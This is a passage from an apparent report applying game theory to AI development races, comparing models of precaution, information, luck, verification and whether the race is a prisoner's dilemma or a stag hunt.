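Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. More capable teams take more precaution but still finish ahead, so a team with capability *c* wins with probability (*c*/μ)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If it cuts its precaution by ε, it overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) higher than its own, where *s*′ is the rate at which precaution rises with capability. The divisor is there because stronger rivals also spend more on safety, which brings the scores closer together than the capabilities. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

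$$\frac{s\,e\,(n-1)}{1-s'}=c.$$

A straight line through zero solves this equation. Putting *s* = *kc* gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and so

$$s=\frac{c}{ne-e+1},$$

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, for example, each sets its precaution at two thirds of its capability.

Under this formula, even a very severe catastrophe may not lead teams to take full precaution. As *e* falls towards 0, precaution rises only to *c*, and if μ = 1 no team ever reaches full precaution. With two teams, the probability of disaster never drops below one third, however bad the disaster is (own calculation from the formula). This happens because the weakest team almost never wins, so its precaution protects almost nobody, and it takes close to none. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own precaution to stay ahead, and each stronger team does the same in turn. The gain from winning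 shrinks as *e* falls, but the scores also bunch together, so a smaller cut is enough to overtake the same number of rivals.

### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader wants as much precaution as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake. To overtake, the second team has to go just below *s* − Δ, and it would then get *s* − Δ in place of the *s*(1 − *e*) that it gets by losing. It is indifferent when

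$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.4. The second team would have to drop its precaution to 0.2 to win, and winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing. The leader takes full precaution once its lead is at least *e*. At an exact tie, precaution is zero because each team can win by taking slightly less than the other.

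The next table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with μ = 1 and *W* = 1 (own calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas).

| Severity *C* | Stakes ratio *e* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0% | 34% | 1% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on how much capabilities vary. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer, with a 3% risk when each team knows only its own capability and 10% when everyone knows everything. A wide spread of capabilities makes it unlikely that both teams are weak, which is the dangerous case under private knowledge, but a near tie at the top, which is the dangerous case under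 public knowledge, remains fairly common.

A public lead lets the leader be careful, so a policy that closes the gap can do harm. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidies that bring developers' capabilities closer together lead them to cut corners when safety greatly reduces performance. When safety reduces performance only slightly, developers stay careful even if their capabilities are close. Lowering the stakes ratio *e* makes the leader more careful. In the earlier example, the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues study lowered *e* from 0.4 to 0.25. A leader that is 0.25 ahead would then raise its precaution from 0.625 to 1 (own calculation).

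In the public case, the second team loses, so its own precaution never takes effect, and the definition of equilibrium allows it to make a choice it would regret if it won. With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, it could take no precaution at all, and the leader would then have to limit its own precaution to 0.2 to stay ahead. Neither team would gain by changing its choice alone. Any precaution by the leader from 0.2 to 0.4 is therefore part of some equilibrium, and the highest of these, 0.4, is Δ/*e* (own calculation).

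### Adding luck

The awkward results above come partly from the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use the logistic contest described earlier, in which a higher score only improves the odds, to study a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory. They measure decisiveness as the inverse of σ, the luck parameter in the moratorium model, so the 2013 model is the limiting case of theirs as σ goes to 0.

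When luck decides everything, both states take full precaution, since cutting corners gains them nothing. If states know nobody's capabilities, or only their own, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness, except where both states take full precaution and the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than a race decided entirely by luck.

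Luck lowers the severity needed for full precaution. With μ = 1, *W* = 1 and nobody informed, full precaution begins at *C* = 1 without luck, at 0.72 when σ = 0.1 and at 0.45 when σ = 0.2. Luck also removes the one-third floor under private knowledge. At σ = 0.1, even a team of zero capability sometimes wins, so it has something to lose by being careless, and all teams take full precaution once *C* passes about 6.2. At σ = 0.01, the threshold is about 71 (own calculations from their formulas). So a bad enough catastrophe makes every team careful unless the team with the better score always wins. Luck also removes the extra equilibria of the public case, because a lagging team that might win has to care about its own precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium remains, and that it approaches Δ/*e* as luck disappears.

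The model's supporting evidence is the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists went on publishing key results on fission. American scientists began concealing their results around 1940. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and additional spending produced more predictable progress. The United States increased its funding and later went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in these years, which made a German victory worse for it. A higher *e* would have had the same effect as a more decisive race, and this one case can't separate the two.

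Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's precaution matters. They make the chance of survival a weighted average of the two states' precaution and find that both states then take less, because each one's precaution counts for only part of the total. The earlier finding, that players pause more readily when each racer may cause its own accident, differs because separate accidents make each careless racer an additional danger. Under an average, two careless states are no more dangerous than one careless winner. For two uninformed teams with no luck, μ = 1 and *W* = 1, full precaution begins at *C* = 1.5 if survival is an equal average, at 1 if only the winner matters, and at 0.5 if each may cause its own accident (own calculations).

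They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and assume that democracies mind it more. When states mind disaster more on average, safety rises or stays the same. A democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

### A technology that might be safe anyway

In all of these models, a winner that takes no precaution is certain to cause a catastrophe. That is a strong assumption, since even pessimistic forecasters give a careless developer some chance of being lucky. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the probability of avoiding catastrophe with no precaution at all, so that the chance of survival when the winner's precaution is *s* becomes

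$$\pi_0+(1-\pi_0)\,s.$$

The rest of this subsection is own calculation. Return to the case where nobody knows any capability and the highest score wins. A team that cuts its precaution by ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win in place of a rival's is now worth *e* times the chance of survival. The cut costs less than before, (1 − π<sub>0</sub>)ε/*n*, because precaution has less work to do. The two balance when

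$$\pi_0+(1-\pi_0)\,s=\frac{\mu(1-\pi_0)}{ne}.$$

If the right-hand side is below π<sub>0</sub>, no level of precaution is low enough to satisfy the equation, and the teams take none. If it is above 1, they take full precaution. So

- precaution is zero when $e\ge\dfrac{\mu(1-\pi_0)}{n\pi_0}$
- precaution is full when $e\le\dfrac{\mu(1-\pi_0)}{n}$

These are corner solutions, equilibria at the edge of the possible range. The original model sets π<sub>0</sub> to 0, which makes the cut-off for zero precaution infinite, so its equilibrium never reaches zero precaution.

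With two teams, μ = 1 and π<sub>0</sub> = 0.8, a team that takes no precaution has a 20% chance of catastrophe if it wins. In this case, precaution is zero when *e* is 0.125 or more and full when *e* is 0.1 or less. If *W* = 1, the teams take no precaution up to *C* = 7, half precaution at *C* = 8, and full precaution from *C* = 9. The next table varies π<sub>0</sub>.

| Risk with no precaution | No precaution up to | Full precaution from | Risk of disaster at *C* = 5 |
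|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | never | *C* = 1 | 0% |
| 50% | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | 0% |
| 20% | *C* = 7 | *C* = 9 | 20% |
| 10% | *C* = 17 | *C* = 19 | 10% |
| 1% | *C* = 197 | *C* = 199 | 1% |

Teams more readily give up all precaution when a technology is less likely to fail without it. Each unit of precaution then prevents less danger, so they lose less by giving it up. A winner that took no precaution also has a good chance of enjoying the prize, so overtaking is worth something even at zero precaution. At *C* = 5, both teams would be better off with a technology that is certain to fail without precaution than with one that would fail 20% of the time. They would take full precaution with the first and each expect 0.5, but take none with the second and each expect −0.6. The most dangerous technology to race for at that severity is one that would fail a quarter of the time without precaution.

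The two corners are always 2 apart on the *C* scale in this table (*nW*/μ apart in general), so for a technology with a small baseline risk, almost all severities lie in one corner or the other.

If capabilities are public, the laggard may drop its precaution to zero while the leader does not. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can always take 0.3 of precaution and still win, since the laggard's precaution cannot go below zero. With public capabilities and no luck, the winner's precaution falls to zero only at a tie.

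### Why the dial has one equilibrium and the switch can have two

In the two-action game, mutual pausing and mutual racing were both equilibria over a range of severities. When uninformed teams instead choose precaution on a continuous scale, there is a single symmetric equilibrium at every severity. Setting π<sub>0</sub> = 0.85 and μ = 3.41 matches the continuous game to the running example. A winner that takes no precaution then has a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a team that takes none against a fully careful rival wins 75% of the time. In the two-action game, mutual pausing is an equilibrium from *C* = 1.22 and mutual racing is one up to *C* = 4.67. In the continuous game, teams take no precaution up to *C* = 2.32 and full precaution from *C* = 2.91 (own calculations, as are the rest of this subsection).

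At *C* = 2, a player facing a fully careful rival gets 0.833 by being fully careful too and 0.804 by taking no precaution, on a scale where a safe win is 1 and catastrophe is 0. If those are its only options, it stays careful. But if it can also take partial precaution, cutting a fifth gives it 0.836. The rival then has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until neither takes any precaution.

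At *C* = 4, small steps lead the other way, toward full precaution. Against a rival that takes no precaution, a team gets 0.765 by also taking none and 0.760 by taking full precaution, so if the choice is all or nothing, both keep racing. If partial precaution is possible, the team can take a fifth of full precaution and get 0.769. Both teams then increase their precaution until it is full.

The switch between racing and pausing has two equilibria because a large jump changes who wins, so a lone racer's recklessness affects the risk of catastrophe more than a lone pauser's caution does. On the dial, a small cut in precaution from equal positions leaves each player's chance of winning near one half, so it adds the same risk at every level. The gain from the cut is larger when both players are careful, because the winner is more likely to avoid catastrophe. The temptation to cut therefore weakens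 as precaution falls, and the gain and the added risk can balance at only one level.

Roussel and colleagues' own contest behaves the same way. At parity, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, their two-action game has both equilibria for severities between 1.59 and 8.86. If the two states could choose any risk between 0 and 15%, they would take the maximum risk up to *C* = 3.25 and pause completely from *C* = 4. The number of equilibria may therefore depend on what a pause looks like in practice. A clear rule, such as a ban on training above a certain size, makes the choice closer to all-or-nothing. That makes mutual caution an equilibrium at lower severities, but it also keeps mutual racing an equilibrium at higher ones.

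### When the least careful player sets the danger

A game in which players choose how much precaution to take can have more than one equilibrium. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every player ends up with a working product and that catastrophe depends on the least restricted one. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser products are stronger, and a player's chance of winning is its strength raised to a power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. A higher α makes an advantage in strength more decisive.

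A player that is more restrained than some rival weakens itself without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match the least restrained player. All players therefore end up at the same level of restraint, even if they value the prize differently. Whether that level can last depends only on the player that wants the prize most. Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, however severe the catastrophe, because no player can reduce the danger alone, but more careful equilibria can also exist. The racers with the same hidden flaw in the earlier section were in this position too.

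Polborn works an example in which the risk of catastrophe rises linearly as restrictions loosen. His payoffs are −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing safely and a prize for winning, which corresponds to 1/*C* in the notation used here when *W* = 1. For two players and *C* = 10, his formula gives a probability of catastrophe in the most careful equilibrium of 6.7% when α = 3 and 42% when α = 30. Every looser level, up to no restrictions at all, is also an equilibrium (own calculations).

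Polborn correctly stresses that however small the prize, a decisive enough race leaves maximal recklessness as the only equilibrium. That result holds severity fixed while decisiveness grows. If decisiveness is fixed instead, a large enough severity always makes some restraint possible. In his example with a maximum risk of 15%, the severity *C* must exceed about 3.8 when α = 3 and about 42 when α = 30 (own calculation). But no severity rules out the reckless equilibrium in this model.

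Polborn also finds that two players are the worst case, provided the prize is no larger than the loss from catastrophe. In the 2013 model with uninformed teams, by contrast, every extra team made things worse. There, a small cut in precaution raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with more rivals the cut is less likely to do harm, since it matters only if that team wins. In Polborn's model, a small cut adds less to a player's chance of winning when there are more rivals, but the harm to the player doesn't shrink, because whoever takes the least precaution endangers everyone, including itself, no matter who wins.

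### Firms that divide a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion from Polborn's earlier work about the effect of adding competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts resources towards speed, which speeds up the race and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. So in races with a shared loss, the effect of extra competitors depends on whether a firm's carelessness can hurt it when it does not win, and on whether new entrants bring new resources.

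They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains in an article on the paper that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The baseline-survival example gives a similar result with the number of teams fixed. With two teams and π<sub>0</sub> = 0.8, each expects 0.4 − 0.2*C* when neither takes precautions. Between *C* = 2 and *C* = 7, that is less than the 0 it would get by losing for certain to a fully careful rival, yet neither team gains by adding any precaution (own calculation).

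The effect of resources on safety also changes at the critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but UChicago Harris reports that in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because the firms spend some of the extra on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if it applies to only a few firms.

These models show which way precaution moves, but not by how much in any real industry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts estimates for three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. When they race, the last stage before AI surpasses human scientists takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same stage takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

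Gan then asks how much of the gap in risk comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from each laboratory ignoring the danger it imposes on the others. If he removes the contest first, over 90% of the gap disappears. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these figures are 69% and 44%.

The 75% and the 18 months are scenario judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his calibration illustrative. He also sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to put half their computing power into research, so any other reason for racing that fast, such as a belief that the danger is much smaller than 75%, would show up in his results as competitive pressure. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits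 the assumed pace.

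## When both equilibria exist

In the running example with *W* = 1, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria at severities from 1.22 to 4.67. Within that range the payoffs alone don't determine what the players will do, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The story behind the stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau supposes that if a hare runs past one of the hunters, he will leave his post to chase it without worrying that his companions lose their deer. He may prefer a hare of his own to a share of the deer, in which case he would leave even if he were sure that the others would stay. Or he may prefer the deer but suspect that somebody else is about to leave.

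The first motive produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player races whatever its rival does, even with proof that the rival has paused. The second produces a stag hunt, in which a player races only because it expects its rival to, so proof that the rival has paused is enough reason to pause too. This is why *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* holds that a treaty between players in a stag hunt needs no enforcement, strictly speaking, once each side is sure that the other will comply.

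The political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that want peace may still arm. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely if the payoffs favour it more strongly, or if each side has more reason to expect it from the other. A more severe catastrophe makes the payoffs favour cooperation more strongly, and inspections give each side more reason to expect it.

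Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) adds that a state may not know its rival's payoffs. Some states would return cooperation and others would exploit it, and Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other state would return it. In the running example, a rival with a stakes ratio *e* of 0.3 will pause if it expects a pause, but a rival with *e* = 0.5 will race regardless. The probability a player assigns to its rival pausing therefore can't exceed the probability it assigns to its rival being trustworthy. Kydd proposes that a trustworthy state make a concession that gives up so much that an exploitative state would not copy it.

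### How sure a player must be

Let *x* be the probability that a player assigns to its rival pausing. From the payoffs given earlier, pausing beats racing by *qp* − *e*(*p* − ½) if the rival pauses. If the rival races, racing beats pausing by *e*(1 − *q*)(*p* − ½) − *q*(1 − *p*). Weighting the first by *x* and the second by 1 − *x*, pausing is the better choice when

$$x\;\ge\;\frac{e(1-q)(p-\frac12)-q(1-p)}{q\,(p-\frac12)(2-e)}.$$

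At *e* = 0.3 in the running example, a player gains 0.0375 by pausing if the rival pauses and loses about 0.026 if the rival races. It should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 41% likely to pause. At *e* = 0.4 the gain shrinks to 0.0125 and the loss grows to 0.0475, so the player needs to be at least 79% sure. The table shows how sure the player must be across the range, with *W* = 1. Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

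| Severity *C* | Stakes ratio *e* | Belief needed in a careful rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 53% |
| 2.33 | 0.30 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 4.67 | 0.176 | 0% |

Every row between the first and the last is a stag hunt, but the evidence a player needs that its rival will hold back ranges from strong at *C* = 1.5 to almost none at *C* = 4. Textbook versions differ just as much. The stag hunt in the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating is a player's best choice there only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If the reward for joint cooperation were 10, as in another example discussed below, 11% would be enough.

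### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed a way to choose between two equilibria. When both players have the same payoffs, the test amounts to asking what a player should do if it thinks its rival equally likely to choose either action. The best reply to that belief belongs to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Setting *x* to one half in the formula above shows that caution is risk-dominant when

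$$e\;<\;\frac{q}{(2-q)(p-\frac12)}.$$

With *q* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.75, the limit is *e* = 0.324, or *C* = 2.08 when *W* = 1. Between *C* = 1.22 and *C* = 2.08, a cautious equilibrium exists, but a player with no idea what its rival will do should race.

When the players have different payoffs, caution is risk-dominant if the minimum probabilities that they must put on each other's caution add up to less than 100%. A player with *e* = 0.4 needs 79%. If its rival also has *e* = 0.4, the total is 158% and racing is risk-dominant. If the rival has *e* = 0.2, it needs only 7%, the total is 87%, and caution is risk-dominant, even though the first player is as tempted as before. A state that visibly fears the catastrophe therefore makes it easier for a more ambitious rival to hold back.

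By the same test, restraint in the RAND model is risk-dominant only when the shared cost *c* exceeds 2(*p* − ½)*G*, twice what a restrained equilibrium requires. If a lone accelerator is certain to come first, the condition becomes *c* > *G*. This matches Abraham and colleagues' summary that cooperation depends on whether the risks outweigh the reward gap.

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gave an equilibrium that is better for everyone priority over one that is risk dominant. In the symmetric race, a joint pause is always better for both players than a joint race, so by that rule they would pause throughout the range where both equilibria exist. Harsanyi later dropped this priority. Players who can talk and are known to be rational might well settle on the better equilibrium, but rivals who suspect each other may not. The belief that a rival is equally likely to pause or race is also only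 a starting assumption.

### What happens when players see slightly different evidence

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a different reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their model, each player receives its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs and knows that the other's estimate is slightly different. Even if the errors are tiny, this can leave only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

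Suppose both players have the same *e*, but each sees only an estimate that can be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction. A player whose estimate is well above 0.45 will race whatever it expects its rival to do. If *e* were 0.445 and both players knew it, a cautious equilibrium would exist. But when a player only has an estimate of 0.445, there is about a 28% chance that its rival's estimate is above 0.45 and the rival will race. The player can therefore be at most 72% confident that its rival will be careful. At *e* = 0.445 it would need to be 98% confident to be careful itself, so it races too. Players with estimates slightly below 0.445 can work this out and will race for the same reason, as will players with progressively lower estimates.

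The chain stops at *e* = 0.324. A player whose reading is exactly at the point where behaviour switches thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it is indifferent only if the belief it needs is 50%, which is the case at 0.324. A similar chain runs upwards from 0.176. A player with a reading below 0.176 pauses whatever it expects its rival to do. A player just above that needs very little confidence that its rival will pause, so it also pauses, and the argument continues up to 0.324. In the limit of very small errors, both players race at severities below 2.08, the severity at which *e* = 0.324, and pause at severities above it.

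Each end of the range must include a value of *e* at which a player's choice doesn't depend on its rival, because the chains start there. In some versions of the race, one end has no such value. In the earlier case where both racers share a hidden flaw, joint racing remains an equilibrium however severe the catastrophe. The downward chain still rules out caution below a severity of about 2.33, but nothing rules out racing above it. The same is true of the RAND model, and of the game in the 2026 essay at every risk short of certain doom.

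The result also assumes that the players' errors are mostly private. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, among others, later showed that both equilibria return if public information is precise enough compared with the players' private information. This is a serious limitation for the AI race, because companies and governments read the same surveys and the same published tests of each other's systems. A joint scientific assessment could help the players settle on a pause, but a widely reported announcement that a rival is speeding up could just as well lead them to settle on racing.

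The chains also require a common value of *e* and many steps of reasoning about what the rival thinks, and few governments are likely to reason that far. In practice, the result is useful as a warning that a cautious equilibrium near the cooperation threshold is fragile, since a small doubt about how the rival sees the danger is enough to destroy it.

### The case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

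Writers on AI often assume the classification without arguing for it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on superintelligence were widely read in Washington, does give an argument. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he calls hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that understand the technology well enough to fear it will also understand that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. He says any arms control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race because breaking out of it is too easy.

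Part of this is a prisoner's dilemma argument, because a state would be tempted to break out even if its rival complied. But Aschenbrenner also mentions the fear that others will break out, and that fear matters only to a state that would otherwise comply.

In 2026, Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, made the stronger claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to strike back deters the other side. But those who worry most about AI think that building it is the same act as using it, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with.

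Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the pro-racing view into a payoff table before criticising it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and a lone abstainer gets 0. They then lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 and the payoff of joint racing to 1, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that winning may not give the winner control over everyone else. Rivals can steal a leading model, copy its methods or sabotage the data centres where it runs.

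Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true of strict dominance. But racing is still weakly dominant, because it ties with restraint against a restrained rival and beats it against a racing one. With those payoffs, a player should pause only if it is completely certain that its rival will too. The two warn that only the order of their numbers matters, and add that cooperation has its own benefits, which would break the tie. Without those benefits, their revised table is exactly on the boundary between the two games.

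Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is about what the rival will do. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to, and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. In the simultaneous game, *x* is the same whatever a player does. Suppose instead that the rival pauses with probability 60% if the player pauses and 20% if the player races. At *e* = 0.4, pausing is then worth 0.733 and racing 0.702, so pausing is better even though 60% is below the 79% the player needs when its choice has no influence on the rival. Their evidence that no race is under way, such as limited government investment and the free movement of researchers, dates from mid-2025.

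### The case that it is a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of the pro-racing side: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care about survival above all. They argue from these premises that a race would risk war, since rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A race would also raise the risk of losing control of the system. Even in the winning state, a small group might use the system to take over the government. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would.

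The table illustrating this gives each side 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. It is a stag hunt only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff. On the usual reading, where the row player's payoff comes first, restraint is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. On the intended reading, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to hold back.

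Their argument that any non-negligible danger produces a trust dilemma depends on what a pause is worth to each side. A small danger is enough to make both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but they also have that preference in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is stable only if each side also prefers it to racing *alone*, which depends on *N*, the value of a standstill in which nobody builds the technology. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion follows if the standstill lasts and each state cares only about survival. Such a state is as safe in the standstill as after its own victory, so *N* is 1 and any added danger is a reason not to race. If the pause instead ends with one side winning, as in the running example, *N* is replaced by 1 − *e*/2. This is only 0.5 for a state that regards a rival's victory as equal to catastrophe, so a small danger will not deter it from racing alone.

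Their own numerical example shows how much trust abstaining can require even when *N* is 1. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as just as disastrous as losing control. So it builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. It would abstain only if it thought China at least 90% likely to hold back. In general, that threshold is 1 − *q*.

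Katzke and Futerman write that verification "could be far from perfect" because the required belief falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. In their example it does fall, but it falls far only when the danger is large. If war, loss of control and a domestic seizure of power each had an independent 25% chance of ruining the project, the total danger would be 58% and the required belief 42%. With 10% for each, the total would be 27% and the required belief 73%. A wider gap also doesn't always lower the required belief. In the contest that Roussel and colleagues use, where a riskier race is also a faster one, raising the risk from 5% to 15% triples the gap at *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 5, but the required belief rises from 5% to 20%.

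*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same classification without assuming that states care only about survival. Its standstill is worth 0, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A player in that game should pause if its belief in a careful rival is at least

$$x=\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{\text{gain from winning}}{\text{loss from doom}}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, players at the essay's 10% risk threshold need to be certain that the other will pause before pausing makes sense. At a 15% risk they need to be 63% sure, and at 20% they need to be 44% sure. Pausing is risk-dominant from about 18%. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the essay's threshold is 50%, but pausing is risk-dominant only from 67%, which is close to what Ash seems to have in mind.

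### Verification and shared benefits

Katzke and Futerman point out that verification, unlike a commitment, changes only a state's beliefs and not its payoffs. They expect a ban on superintelligence to be unusually practical to verify, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that rivals can observe from outside and that civilian life doesn't yet depend on. Inspections of ordinary military AI, by contrast, would reveal too much about a state's other forces. They concede that verification gets harder if developers learn to train superintelligent systems across many small sites or with much less computing power.

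Suppose inspectors catch a racing state 80% of the time and never accuse a careful one. A clean report then makes a player more confident that its rival is careful. At *e* = 0.4, a player needs to be 79% sure of this to pause, and a clean report is enough if it started out 43% sure. At *e* = 0.3, the starting belief can be as low as 12%. Below the cooperation threshold, inspections alone don't help, because a player there races even against a rival it knows to be careful.

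The 80% figure comes from *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), which adds a new reason to cooperate to the race. In its model, AI developers choose repeatedly whether to cooperate and whether to share what they know. Shared knowledge goes into a common pool, which is worth more to each developer as more of them contribute. Young sketches a proof that lasting cooperation is possible if these network effects are strong enough, verification is cheap enough and punishment is severe enough.

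The first and third conditions together imply a stronger result than Young draws from them. In his notation, cooperating yields *μβ* and defecting yields *λα*. The network condition makes *μβ* larger than the punishment, and the punishment condition makes the punishment larger than *λα*. Cooperation therefore yields more than defection in each round even without the threat of punishment, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs also contain no term for a shared catastrophe, so its severity does not affect the result.

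His extra ingredient can still be added to the race. If a joint pause gives each player a benefit worth 0.02, on a scale where winning safely is 1 and catastrophe is 0, the cooperation threshold in the running example falls from *C* = 1.22 to 0.89. At *e* = 0.4, the belief needed falls from 79% to 59%. The sharing has to depend on compliance, because a benefit that a player could keep while racing in secret would not lower either number.

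### The values each side needs

Solving the earlier conditions for *q* gives the two thresholds in each cell of the table. The first is the minimum risk from a racing winner at which joint restraint is an equilibrium, *e*(1 − 1/(2*p*)). The second is the minimum risk at which caution is also risk-dominant.

| Stakes ratio *e* | Lone racer wins 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17%, 18% | 33%, 40% | 44%, 57% | 50%, 67% |
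| 0.5 | 8%, 10% | 17%, 22% | 22%, 33% | 25%, 40% |
| 0.2 | 3%, 4% | 7%, 10% | 9%, 15% | 10%, 18% |
| 0.02 | 0.3%, 0.4% | 0.7%, 1% | 0.9%, 1.6% | 1%, 2% |

Aschenbrenner and Ash are in the top right. They think a rival's victory would be close to the worst possible outcome and that a side which breaks out of a pause would almost certainly win. Under those assumptions the race remains a prisoner's dilemma whether the risk is 15% or 40%. The 2026 essay also assumes that a lone builder would certainly win, and it is in the right-hand column too, at *e* = 0.2 if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and *e* = 0.02 if it is ninety-nine times as bad. It therefore disagrees with Ash more about *e* than about the probability of doom.

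Theft and sabotage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, move the game to the left because they make a lone racer less likely to keep its lead. They also move it down, because losing is less frightening when the winner gains no lasting control. Katzke and Futerman accept the top row, where victory is decisive and defeat is as bad as ruin, and they escape the prisoner's dilemma only if a standstill can last or if the three dangers they describe are large in total. With the running example's 15% risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *e* is above 0.45 if a lone racer wins three times in four, and above 0.30 if it always wins.

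## Races in which players can slow down and speed up

In most of the games so far, players choose once. Real competitors can watch each other, slow down and speed up again, so a firm that slows down may soon learn whether its rival has too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In the model, firms that care only about their own profits sometimes hold back. A disaster always wipes out all their future profits, so whether they hold back depends mainly on how likely it is.

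### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, the fastest it can go. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, and neither firm can speed it up.

The danger depends on the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a yearly rate called the hazard, which stays the same or grows as the frontier rises further above the threshold. Existing systems cause the danger, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until safety catches up.

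A firm's profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α larger than β. Both firms' profits therefore rise when they advance together, but each firm would rather advance alone. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. This rate must exceed α − β, because otherwise an endless race without a disaster would have infinite value.

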